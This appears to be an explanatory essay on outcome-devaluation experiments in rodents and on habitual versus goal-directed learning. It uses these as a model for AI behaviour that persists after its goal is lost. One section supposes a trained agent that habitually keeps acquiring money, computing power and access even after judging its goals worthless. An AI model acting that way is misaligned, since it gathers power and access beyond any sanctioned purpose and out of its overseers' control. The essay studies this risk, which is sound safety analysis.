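# Outcome devaluation and habit as a model of AI behavior that outlives its goal

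## What outcome devaluation tests, and why it bears on an AI that loses faith in its goals

Outcome devaluation is an experimental procedure from the psychology of learning. It tests whether an animal that has learned to work for a reward stops working once the reward becomes worthless to it. For instance, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, in another room without the lever, it eats the same pellets and becomes ill. After this happens a few times, it stops eating them. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses.

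If the rat presses less than a healthy rat with the same training, it has combined what it learned about the lever, that it brings pellets, with what it learned separately about pellets, that they are bad. If it presses just as much, it is working for food it would refuse to eat, and psychologists usually call such pressing a habit. A trained AI could in principle end up in a similar position if it concluded that its goals were worthless after training had already built up a large stock of well-practised behavior.

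### Training, devaluation, test

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, ran a recent version of the experiment with twenty rats. During training, the rats had two levers and two signals, a steady light with background noise and a flashing light with a clicker. A sucrose pellet became available after a random wait, which averaged 15 seconds at first and 30 seconds later on, and the rat collected it with its next press of the lever that went with the current signal.

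For the devaluation phase, the experimenters moved each rat to an empty mouse cage in a dim, quiet room and gave it 15 grams of pellets for half an hour. Right afterwards, they injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other half with harmless salt solution. After three days of this, the rats given lithium chloride had developed an aversion to the pellets. Both groups then went back to the levers and the signals for an extinction test, in which no rewards arrive. The rats with the aversion pressed about as much as the others.

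The test has to compare groups of rats because watching one rat can't show whether illness reduced its pressing. A rat that presses forty times might have pressed eighty times had it stayed healthy.

The rat is made ill away from the lever because, if it fell sick after pressing and eating, it could learn that sickness follows pressing. It would then stop pressing even if it didn't know what the lever produces. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) explains that the value of the reward has to change while the action is absent. Any drop in pressing must then come from something the rat already knew about the lever. The other room isn't essential, and some experimenters use the training box with the lever withdrawn.

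Experimenters withhold pellets during the test for a similar reason. If pellets kept dropping, the rat would taste one, find it disgusting, and immediately learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. Even a rat acting purely out of habit would soon slow down. Withholding the pellets prevents this, but every rat can still learn that the lever no longer delivers them. Pressing therefore tends to fade in both groups, which is another reason to have a control group. Turner and Balleine followed their extinction test with a rewarded one, in which the sickened rats did press less, so the aversion was strong enough to affect their behavior.

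Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used fullness instead of illness to devalue a reward. Their mice pressed a lever for a nutritional drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. On one test day, each mouse had 45 minutes in its home cage to drink as much as it liked of the flavor it had worked for. On another day, it could do the same with the other flavor. Each time, it then spent ten minutes with the lever, which gave no reward. A mouse is about equally full on both days, so a difference in pressing reflects the value of that particular drink rather than a general loss of appetite. This design requires a second outcome that keeps its value.

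### Goal-directed action and habit

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must act on knowledge of what the action leads to, and it must want that outcome when it chooses. Devaluation mainly tests the second condition. To test the first, experimenters can deliver the reward whether or not the animal presses, and see whether it notices that pressing has become pointless.

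A habit is a response that a situation triggers because of past training, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. *Motivational control of habits* borrows older wording from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who described a habit as "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus".

Psychologists trace goal-directed action and habit to different associations. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes goal-directed action as resting on a link between an action and its outcome, such as pressing and getting pellets. Habit rests on a link between a situation and a response, such as being in the box and pressing. The pellets helped form this second link during training but are not part of it, so spoiling them afterwards leaves it intact. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that all learned behavior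 of this sort consisted of situation-response links. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, contradicted this view by finding that rats pressed less once they had an aversion to the food they had been earning.

The test is more informative when the animal presses less, because that is positive evidence that the outcome matters to it. Undiminished pressing is only a failure to find a difference, and Turner and Balleine warn that a confused animal, or one with impaired goal-directed control, would produce the same result. They therefore wanted a further sign of habit, which was that each signal should prompt the animal to press the lever associated with it, as happened with their rats. Insensitivity to devaluation is a symptom of habit, but defining habit by it alone is weak.

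The result of a devaluation test may also depend on which outcome is devalued. Eder and Dignath imagine a man called Tom who opens a beer every evening after work. He may no longer drink it for thirst or taste, which makes it a habit in the technical sense, but it is still part of his plan to enjoy the evening. So a habit can be insensitive to its immediate result while a more distant goal keeps the person in the situation that triggers it. Tom may keep drinking for a while if the beer is spoiled, but he may never open the fridge if his evening is.

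### The same distinction in a machine

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. When a network chooses actions, the mapping it uses from situations to actions is called its policy. For an agent built on a language model, the situation is mostly the text in its input, and an action is more text, which may be a command that another program runs.

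In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the policy network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is an input to the algorithm, and nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent the score, let alone have it as a goal.

Learners of this kind can choose in two different ways, which a small maze can illustrate. The learner turns left or right at the first junction, then left or right again at the next. Left then right leads to a box worth 4 points, left then left to nothing, right then left to 2 points, and right then right to 3. A model-free learner uses past rewards to learn which turns are best, without predicting where they lead. After enough runs, it has a cached value for each turn at each junction, which is a stored estimate of how much reward has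 followed that turn, and it takes the turn with the highest value. A model-based learner keeps something like a map, and at the time of choice it predicts where each route ends and evaluates that ending. Both learners go left, then right, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them run the maze.

We now carry each learner straight to the best box, where it finds only 1 point. On its next run, the model-based learner uses the new value in its map and goes right twice, for 3 points. The model-free learner still goes left because no run has yet corrected its stored values, and it needs more runs through the maze before it changes course. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a local change in the world needs only a local change in a model, whereas cached values that depend on distant consequences take much more learning to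 correct. This is a small example of outcome devaluation, and it is why many researchers pair model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free learning with habit.

Habit corresponds only loosely to model-free control. Dolan and Dayan treat model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, notes a long-standing mismatch between experimental and computational definitions of habit. In the experimental definition Collingwood gives, a habit forms when an animal regularly performs an action in the same context, whatever the outcome, whereas the model-free learner in the maze learns its preferences entirely from reward.

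A rat in an extinction test keeps learning and eventually stops responding. Developers usually freeze the weights of the AI system they release, so it can't unlearn a response this way. It can still behave differently when its input changes, because its policy covers many situations and new information is part of the situation. An agent that reads "the customer has cancelled" may stop at once without any change to its weights. Frozen weights are therefore not proof of habit. Neither is model-free training, because a model-free policy can follow a changed goal if the current goal appears in the input and training covered enough similar cases.

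Adam Shimi made an early comparison between the psychologists' distinction and goal-directedness in AI safety in an Alignment Forum post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. Shimi started from an example by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which one program plays tic-tac-toe by searching through possible moves and another plays identically by looking up its moves in a giant table. Only the first looks goal-directed. The example resembles the maze, but Shimi also noted where the comparison fails. Someone might have written the table by hand, so it need not have been learned. A robot that twitches forever has no goal, but it hardly has a habit either, since habits at least suited the environment that formed them. Shimi thought the two notions were linked, but left open whether they were the same and whether the link would help safety research. Shah replied that powerful model-free game-players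 such as AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, still seem fairly goal-directed, and that there is a smooth range between the extremes.

Researchers have not since settled how to measure goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines a behavioral measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed the year before, and finds that it gives strange answers in some cases and cannot be computed in others. Attempts to measure goal-directedness from a network's internals have trouble defining what counts as goal-directed. A devaluation test has the advantage of being much narrower. It checks whether one action depends on the current value of one outcome, not how goal-directed the system is overall.

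### If an agent concludes that its goals are worthless

Suppose a company trains an agent to run long projects by writing software, renting computing power, obtaining passwords and permissions, and persuading people to help. The agent later concludes that its goals are worthless, or that nothing matters at all. What does it do next?

An AI that loses faith in its goals might sit idle or decline further work. It might act erratically, choosing by chance or accidents of wording because it has no basis for ranking one action above another. Or it might go on much as before, which could include gathering resources and influence. Money, computing power and access help with almost any project, so training on many projects could repeatedly reward the AI for acquiring them.

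The habit model gives one reason to expect the agent to keep acquiring access. If acquiring access has become a response to the situation "a project is under way", that situation can trigger it even without the goal. The same behavior could also occur because the agent's verdict on its goal is only words, unconnected to whatever selects its actions, or because the agent is still pursuing some goal that the verdict did not affect. Neither of these is a habit, but all three could look alike from outside.

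The possibility matters because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes, most discussion of AI alignment rests in some way on the assumption that advanced AIs will be goal-directed. On that assumption, an AI that truly gave up its goals would also give up its reasons for seeking power. But if some of its power-seeking is habitual, that behavior could continue after the goals are gone.

### Four things that might lose their value

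In the rat experiment, it is fairly clear what the experimenter has devalued. The pellet was the reward in training, it is what the rat expects from the lever, and it is what made the rat ill. In an AI, different things can fill these roles, so "devaluing the outcome" has at least four possible meanings. An example is an agent that developers trained to write code and that is now moving a customer's records to a new database.

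During training, the agent earned a reward of one point whenever its code passed a set of automatic checks. The developers could devalue passing the checks by no longer giving the point. If training continues, the policy will gradually shift. If the weights are frozen, the agent receives no points anyway, so the change has no effect on it. If it then keeps trying to pass the checks, this shows only that it is no longer being trained.

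Training may have given the network a goal, in the form of an internal representation of some outcome that guides its choices. The outcome could be passing the checks, pleasing the customer, or something the developers never intended. This would be the closest counterpart to the rat's pellet, but it is also the hardest to test. An experimenter would have to find the representation, which may not exist, lower the outcome's value without directly altering the action, and then confirm that the devaluation had worked, as Turner and Balleine did by offering pellets again.

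The customer can devalue the task in the agent's instructions by writing that she has deleted the old records and no longer needs the move. This is easy to arrange and works with frozen weights, since the message is just more input. If the agent carries on, something has gone wrong, though the cause may be inattention rather than habit. If it stops, that does not prove it weighed the outcome, because training may have rewarded stopping after such messages, which would make stopping a trained response to a cue.

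An agent that concludes its goals are worthless devalues every outcome at once, through its own reasoning rather than an experimenter's intervention. In the animal experiments, a mouse full of chocolate drink still values vanilla, and a rat that abandons the lever can do something it likes better, but this agent has no valued alternative left. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats had to taste the sucrose again after their illness before they pressed less for it, and others, by Robert Rescorla, in which they pressed less without needing to taste it again. It is unclear what would correspond to that second taste for an agent that has only reasoned its way to a conclusion. It could write that its goals are worthless while the process that selects its actions stays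 as training left it.

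## The rat experiments: when responding survives devaluation and when it stops

Devaluation experiments with rats and mice have produced conflicting results. Some animals keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat, while others with far more practice stop. Researchers have traced much of the difference to training: how many rewards the animal earned, how closely its rewards tracked its effort, whether it worked for one food or two, and what signalled that it could start pressing. The test's location also matters. Any trained AI has had a lot of practice, but long practice alone is a poor predictor of whether responding survives devaluation.

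### Amount of training and reward schedule

In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments, hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a second food for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, while a control group acquired an aversion to the free food. Both groups had come to dislike a familiar food, but only the first had lost its reason to press, and it pressed less in the extinction test. Later tests, in which the rats could work for food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

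Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Some rats earned about 100 rewards by pressing before the food lost its value, and others earned about 500. The rats that had earned 100 pressed less afterwards, as in the earlier experiments, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing. This is the classic evidence that practice turns an action into a habit.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that whether responding survives devaluation also depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, the number of pellets depends on the number of presses. If one press in ten delivers a pellet on average, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait averages 30 seconds, a rat that presses forty times a minute gets hardly more pellets than one that presses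 twenty times. After devaluation, rats trained on the ratio schedule pressed less, but rats trained on the interval schedule did not.

Dickinson proposes that an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. Interval schedules weaken that correlation from the start. Long training might also weaken it, because a practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it slows down. Bouton notes that this idea dominates the field, although surprisingly few experiments have tested whether it explains habits formed through long training.

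Manusky and colleagues separated the effect of practice from that of the schedule in a 2026 experiment with mice whose heads were fixed in place. All 27 mice first learned to press for a drink that came with every press, then spent a day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds before moving to one averaging 30 seconds. One group trained on the 30-second schedule for two days and the other for seven, at an hour a day. In the test with the two flavors, the mice trained for two days pressed less when they were full of the flavor they had earned, but the mice trained for seven days did not. An interval schedule evidently does not create a habit at once, since the two-day group stayed goal-directed on the same schedule.

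The mice also took an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and each press restarted the clock. Over an hour, the longer-trained mice pressed more and so got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test with no drinks. This result is harder to interpret than the devaluation result, because mice with more practice might press more in any test, even if they have no habit. The devaluation test avoids this problem by comparing each mouse with itself.

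Five extra days is not much, and habits can apparently form even faster. Neuroscience News describes a two-stage training procedure, developed at Kyoto University, that produced habits in mice within four days.

### Long training that left rats goal-directed

Other rats have trained for much longer without forming a habit. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) taught rats two actions, each earning a different food. As Eder and Dignath recount, the experimenters paired one food with a toxin after extensive training, then let the rats choose between the two actions in an extinction test. The rats specifically reduced the action that had earned the devalued food.

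After the food was devalued, rats often pressed the lever less but did not stop completely, and some psychologists took the remaining responding as evidence of habit. Eder and Dignath doubt this interpretation. A rat may keep pressing to find out whether the lever will deliver food again. The aversion may also be incomplete, because a rat that starts to dislike a food can refuse the rest and so avoid the full treatment. If it still finds the food slightly attractive, it has some reason to press.

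Dickinson's correlation idea suggests one reason why a second food would make a difference. A rat with two levers that earn different foods has to leave one lever to press the other, and each time it switches, one food stops coming and the other starts. It keeps getting evidence about what each action brings, however long training lasts. Turner and Balleine's rats also had two levers, but both earned the same pellets, and their pressing survived devaluation. That fits the explanation, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

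Training with a second outcome may make habits less likely, but it does not rule them out. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice extensively on two levers with two different rewards, and the extensively practised action became habitual.

Another negative result comes from rats working for alcohol. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, trained rats on a schedule that rewarded every third lever press on average. They tested 47 animals after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Before each test, the rats could drink either alcohol or weak sugar water for 45 minutes. They then spent ten minutes at the levers without reward. They pressed much less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar water, and the additional sessions made no reliable difference.

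Alcohol is a sedative, so the rats might simply have been drowsy. Smeets and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker alcohol solution, and in a separate control they replaced the sugar water with plain water. Both gave the same result. Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time and others became more sensitive. But the rats that looked most addicted on other measures, such as how hard they worked for alcohol and whether they drank it when it tasted bitter, shifted no more towards habit than the rats that looked least addicted.

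The ratio schedule may have helped keep these rats goal-directed. Alternatively, Smeets and colleagues suggest that experiments may disagree because some use stronger cues than others.

### Cues that start the behavior

In many lever experiments, the lever is available throughout the session, with no particular cue for the rat to begin. Everyday habits usually have a trigger, so Eric Thrailkill, Bouton and colleagues let rats earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on, on an interval schedule that also averaged 30 seconds. Bouton reports that the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

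The experimenters then tried an eight-minute tone, and this time extended training did produce a habit. But the longer tone both gave the rat more time to press without interruption and made a pellet nearly certain to arrive before the tone ended. About half of the 30-second tones had ended without a pellet.

To distinguish between these explanations, Thrailkill and colleagues used the 30-second tone again. One group of rats could earn at least one pellet during every tone, and another group could do so during only half of the tones. Both groups earned the same total number of pellets. The rats that could count on a pellet formed a habit, and the others stayed goal-directed. The experimenters later got the same result with six-second tones.

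Bouton thinks an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes fully predictable, but keeps attending if half the tones bring no pellet, because it can't predict which ones will. He bases this on a theory of conditioning by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, in which animals pay less attention to a cue as they learn exactly what it predicts. Experiments on conditioning support the theory, but the lever experiments varied how predictable the pellet was and did not measure attention directly.

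The results are hard to reconcile with the correlation idea. Rats in these experiments press a lot during the tone, when pressing is rewarded, and very little outside it, when it isn't. They therefore keep experiencing a correlation between pressing and reward, yet some of them form habits.

Manusky and colleagues chose an interval schedule because they expected unpredictable rewards to encourage habit. That expectation can be reconciled with Bouton's finding if the two concern different kinds of predictability. On an interval schedule, a rat can't tell which press will be rewarded, but it may still be certain that some press will be rewarded before the tone ends.

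A lever that appears only when a trial begins is an especially noticeable cue. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) kept the lever retracted between trials. Inserting the lever started a trial, and the fifth press earned the reward and made the lever retract. In one experiment, five rats worked for sugar solution and five for grain pellets. The sugar group was insensitive to devaluation by fullness after just five sessions of this procedure, and again after 17 and 43 sessions, while the pellet group stayed sensitive throughout.

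This is notable because rewarding every fifth press is a ratio schedule, which should favor goal-directed action. In a comparison experiment with the same sugar and schedule, rats whose lever was always in the box were goal-directed. But calling the habit rapid may be misleading. The rats that formed it had seven simpler training sessions first, and each could have earned as many as 360 rewards by the first devaluation test, about the number Bouton gives for a habit without a special cue. The lever's arrival may have mattered less for how fast the habit formed than for whether one formed at all on this schedule.

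Rats in the pellet group pressed less when they were full, but not after a conditioned taste aversion or during a period when free pellets arrived between trials and made pressing less necessary. The first test would classify the rats as goal-directed and the other two as habitual. Vandaele and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

Thrailkill and colleagues later compared two cues for pressing, the insertion of the lever and a tone. Pressing became habitual with either cue, but only after extended training. They then left half the trials unrewarded. This kept the rats goal-directed when the cue was the tone, as before, but rats cued by the lever still formed a habit. Bouton suspects that the lever is so salient that unrewarded trials do little to weaken it as a signal, but he admits that he does not fully understand the difference.

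The insertion of a lever is not enough to make responding habitual either. In the alcohol experiment, the levers also retracted after each reward and returned to signal a new trial, but the rats stayed goal-directed for over 100 sessions.

Cues can also prolong work for a devalued food without any habit in the strict sense. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which hungry rats learned that one signal came before sucrose and another before pellets, with nothing to press or pull. Separately, they learned to earn one food by pulling a chain and the other by pressing a lever. In a later test, each signal made the rats work harder at the action that earned the matching food. They had never performed that action with the signal present during training, so no direct link between signal and response could have formed. An aversion to one of the foods reduced work for it overall, but its signal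 still increased that work.

This effect can disappear when the aversion is strong enough. In another experiment that Eder and Dignath review, the usual illness treatment left the boost intact, but the boost vanished when the experimenters put the sucrose directly into the rats' mouths, so that they could not avoid tasting it. Some of the persistence reported in the literature may therefore have occurred because the food still had some value.

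### What ends a habit

Persistence in these experiments is usually measured over minutes. The test lasted ten minutes for both the mice and the alcohol-trained rats, so passing the test for habit does not show that a rat would keep pressing indefinitely.

Delivering the devalued food can reduce pressing, as it did when Turner and Balleine's rats got pellets again, but the effect is not always clear so quickly. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013) gave rats six daily injections of cocaine or salt solution and later taught them to press a new lever for a new kind of pellet. They tested each rat twice, once when it was full of those pellets and once when it was full of another kind. During five minutes without reward, the cocaine group pressed about equally in both tests, while the salt-solution group pressed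 less when full of the pellets the lever had earned.

The lever then began to deliver pellets again. Over the next ten minutes, the two groups taken together pressed less when they were full of the pellets on offer, and the groups did not differ reliably. But the cocaine group analyzed alone still showed no significant reduction. With 11 rats in each group, this leaves open whether tasting the food had corrected the habit. In the omission test with mice, the longer-trained animals kept losing drinks for an hour, so experience may not correct a habit at once.

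Even when delivering the devalued outcome slows the rat's responding, this doesn't show that the rat has become goal-directed again, since a rat acting out of habit would slow down too. To detect a return to goal-directed action, the experimenter has to change something else and then run a normal extinction test.

Bouton's laboratory found that a surprise can make a habitual response sensitive to devaluation again. The experimenters trained rats for long enough to form a habit, and gave some of them a single session in which the usual grain pellets changed to sucrose pellets, or the reverse. They then devalued the original food. In the extinction test, rats that had experienced the switch pressed the lever less, while the others kept pressing.

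Another experiment used a surprise that didn't involve pressing. After devaluing the reward, the experimenters gave some of the rats an unrelated food in their home cages for half an hour just before the test. This made their pressing sensitive to the earlier devaluation. Bouton suggests that an unexpected food may act as a change of context or may revive attention to food-seeking in general, but the experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

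Moving the rat to a different box can also end a habit. In an experiment by Michael Steinfeld and Bouton, rats learned to press in one box and then had much longer training in a second box with a different look, smell and feel. The experimenters devalued the pellets in both boxes so that the rats would have the aversion wherever they were tested. The rats pressed out of habit in the second box but were goal-directed when they returned to the first. In a further experiment, rats were also goal-directed in a third box where they had never pressed before. A general drop in pressing in unfamiliar surroundings can't explain these results, because the rats were always compared with rats that had no aversion.

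So the habit had not replaced the rat's knowledge of what the lever produced. A recent model by Omar Perez and Dickinson assumes that habit learning erases this knowledge. Bouton argues that the model would need significant changes to explain how goal-directed action returns so easily. He proposes instead that the familiar situation activates the habit, which suppresses goal-directed control while the rat stays there.

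A habit that seems to have gone can also return. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats extensively in one box, devalued the pellets, and then let the rats press without reward in a second box until they had almost stopped. When the rats went back to the first box, they began to press again, and the devaluation did not affect how much they pressed. Several minutes of unrewarded pressing in the second box had stopped the behavior there without removing the habit in the first.

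*Habit and persistence* (2024) finds surprisingly little evidence that habits generally last longer than goal-directed actions. The clearer difference is that habits are more tied to their context. This matters for anyone using habit to explain stubborn behavior, because an action can be insensitive to the value of its outcome without resisting every sort of change. Much of the evidence on surprise and context comes from Bouton's laboratory, so replications by others using different tasks would make it more secure.

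### Switching off the habit circuit

The evidence so far for two kinds of control comes from behavior alone. Brain studies provide independent evidence, because damage can remove either kind and spare the other, depending on the area.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, before training rats to press for sucrose on interval schedules. After the rats acquired an aversion to sucrose, those with intact brains kept pressing, as expected after interval training, but those with damage pressed less. The damaged rats had learned to press and had acquired a similar aversion, but they had not formed the habit. Damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect.

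Killcross and Coutureau (2003) found a similar division in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In intact rats, a response was sensitive to devaluation after brief training but not after long training. Damage to the prelimbic area removed goal-directed control, leaving rats insensitive to devaluation even after brief training. Damage to the infralimbic area instead removed habit, and those rats stayed sensitive even after long training.

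These lesions were made before training, so they may have prevented habits from forming, and they don't show what happens to an existing habit. In an experiment cited by Eder and Dignath, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic area in rats that had already been overtrained, and goal-directed responding returned.

Manusky and colleagues did the equivalent in the dorsolateral striatum. They used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor that let a drug quiet them. Control mice received a virus without the receptor, and both groups got the drug only before tests, after training was over. The overtrained control mice behaved habitually, but the overtrained mice with quieted neurons pressed less for the devalued drink. They also pressed less in the omission test and collected more drinks. The knowledge needed for goal-directed action had therefore survived overtraining,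 but the active habit circuit had kept it from guiding behavior.

The infralimbic and prelimbic areas do not correspond perfectly to habitual and goal-directed control. Bouton describes a study by Shipman and colleagues in which rats had one extensively trained response and one newer response. Inactivating the infralimbic area reduced the older response and inactivating the prelimbic area reduced the newer one, as the standard account predicts. But devaluation reduced both responses, so neither was a habit. The infralimbic area may therefore support extensively trained behavior, whether or not it is habitual.

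Follow-up experiments showed that the training procedure explained why the older response had not been a habit. The rats had learned the newer response in a different box, in sessions mixed in with the last sessions on the older one. Without the sessions in the other box, the older response was a habit. Giving rats free pellets in that box, with no second response to learn, was enough to make the older response goal-directed again.

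An animal can also perform the same action either out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. UC San Diego's *How the Brain Makes and Breaks a Habit* describes mice that learned to press the same kind of lever for the same food in two settings, one that favored habit and one that favored goal-directed action. Healthy mice shifted readily between the two. The researchers were studying the orbitofrontal cortex, another frontal area, and one of them, Christina Gremel, said that habit takes over when this area is less active.

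### Conditions that favor persistence

Repetition makes a habit more likely, but no fixed number of repetitions produces one. Adams saw habits after 500 rewards, while Thrailkill and colleagues saw none after more than 1,000. The amount of practice seems to matter mostly in combination with the other conditions. An interval schedule, where extra responses earn few extra rewards, also makes a habit more likely.

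An animal is also more likely to keep responding after devaluation when it has only one action and one outcome. If it can choose between different foods, it has reason to keep track of what each action brings, although Bar Or and Klavir's mice formed a habit even with such a choice.

Strong cues help sustain habits, particularly when reward reliably follows them. A lever that slides into the box can support a habit even when reward follows only half the time, whereas a tone with the same reward rate tends to leave the animal goal-directed. Cues may also keep an animal working for a devalued outcome through processes other than habit.

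Finally, the context has to stay much the same. Bouton uses the term to include the passage of time, hunger, stress and the effects of drugs, as well as the walls and smell of the box. A rat is therefore most likely to keep working for food it no longer wants if it has pressed a single lever for a single food in the same box for weeks, and nothing seems unusual when the test begins.

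## How a learner can keep working for an outcome it no longer values

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse must be choosing its action by a process that ignores the food's current value. Researchers have proposed several such processes. The rat may rely on an outdated estimate of the value of pressing, repeat whatever it usually does in that box, or run through a practised sequence of movements as a single unit. A more capable learner may also choose its goal by habit and then plan intelligently how to reach it. These processes can all produce the same result in a basic devaluation test, but they differ in how long the behavior lasts, whether it carries over to new settings, and what would end it.

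### Cached values and planning

The model-free learner from the maze is the simplest case. For a single action such as pressing, it stores a cached value Q and updates it after every press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the press, and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the learner got and the reward it expected. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, each press moves Q a tenth of the way towards the latest reward.

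A model-based learner, or planner, works out the value of pressing at the moment of choice:

V(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) × U(outcome)

P is the probability that pressing leads to a given outcome, U is what that outcome is worth to the learner now, and Σ means a sum over all possible outcomes. A fall in U changes V immediately, but Q changes only after another press.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, resting is worth 0.2, α is 0.1, and each learner takes the option with the higher value. Q starts at 0, so the cached learner makes its first three presses by exploring. Q is then above 0.2, and the learner presses by choice. After 50 rewarded presses, Q is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. The planner has learned that every press brings a pellet, so it values pressing at 1.

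Illness then lowers the value of a pellet to −1 while the lever is out of reach. Back at the lever, the planner calculates that pressing is worth −1 and rests at once. The cached learner still has a Q of 0.995, so it presses. If no pellets come, r is 0 and each press reduces Q by a tenth. Q is 0.205 after 15 presses and 0.184 after 16, at which point the learner stops. If spoiled pellets come, r is −1 and Q drops to 0.178 after five presses, so the learner stops sooner. If learning is switched off (α = 0), Q stays at 0.995 and the learner never stops.

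A cached learner that still values pellets would also stop after 16 unrewarded presses. An experimenter who compared it in an extinction test with the learner that no longer values them would therefore find no effect of devaluation, even though both eventually stopped pressing.

Extra practice barely changes these numbers. After 10 rewarded presses the learner would make 12 more without pellets, and after 500 it would make 16. The learner ignores devaluation almost from the start, so cached values alone can't explain why Adams's rats became insensitive to it only after long training. Explaining that requires a second controller and an account of how control passes from one to the other.

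When reward comes only after several steps, the rule needs one more term. In Q-learning, which Carvalho and colleagues describe as the standard method of this type, the learner updates each action towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Information about the end of a route therefore spreads back one step at a time, through repeated experience. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, add that the learner can't subtract the devalued part from the total because it never stored what the total contains.

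A cached learner's behavior in an unfamiliar setting depends on how it stores values. If it keeps a separate entry for each situation, it has no stored value for the new one, so the devalued action has no advantage. Many learners instead estimate values from features of the situation, so they may give the action its old value in a new room that resembles the old one.

### How control passes between them

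In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain runs both methods in parallel and uses whichever estimate of each action's value is less uncertain. In their model, each method keeps a probability distribution over an action's possible values, and the variance of that distribution measures the method's uncertainty.

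A planner learns a lot from a little experience, because one new observation about the world affects every value it calculates. But each step it looks ahead adds some error, since no brain can search every branch. Looking up a cached value takes almost no calculation, but the value becomes accurate only after a lot of experience. The model also assumes that the world may change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither controller is ever completely certain.

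Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then enter the food tray. Both controllers began equally uncertain, but the planner's estimates were more certain early in training. With more training, the cached value of pressing the lever became more certain than the planner's estimate, which required looking an extra step ahead, and pressing became insensitive to devaluation. The planner kept its advantage for entering the tray, which was right next to the food. It also kept its advantage for pressing when the simulated rat could earn two foods with two actions, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities. This fits the finding that real rats stayed goal-directed when they worked for two foods.

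Distance from the reward had a similar effect in real rats. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were full and no food came, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Drummond and Niv compare this with expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rely on general knowledge of good positions but near the end calculate the possible moves.

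The theory also offers another explanation of incentive learning, in which some rats have to taste a food again after illness before they work less for it. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system learns the food's new value from the taste. Daw and colleagues suggest that this system already has the new value, and that the taste makes it certain enough to take over from the caching system. If they are right, rats with a damaged caching system should work less for the food without tasting it again.

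The theory has more trouble explaining Bouton's experiments with tones, in which rats stayed goal-directed when half the tones brought nothing. A rat that knows exactly how often a tone brings a pellet is not uncertain in the theory's sense, even if it can't predict the next trial. An irregular reward takes longer to estimate, which might explain some of this result, but the simulations did not address it.

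Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, treat the problem as one of time. They assume that planning gives the right answer but is slow, and that the learner could have been earning rewards by habit in the meantime. It should plan only when

value of perfect information > average reward rate × planning time

The value of perfect information is the learner's expected gain from knowing an action's true value. Knowing it helps only if it would change the choice, either because the action that looked best is worse than the runner-up or because another action is better than the one that looked best. The learner estimates this gain from how much the likely ranges of its cached values overlap. Early in training the ranges overlap a lot, so planning is worthwhile. After long practice with one clearly better action, they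 hardly overlap, and the learner acts from habit. If two actions are equally good, their ranges keep overlapping however long training lasts, so the learner keeps planning.

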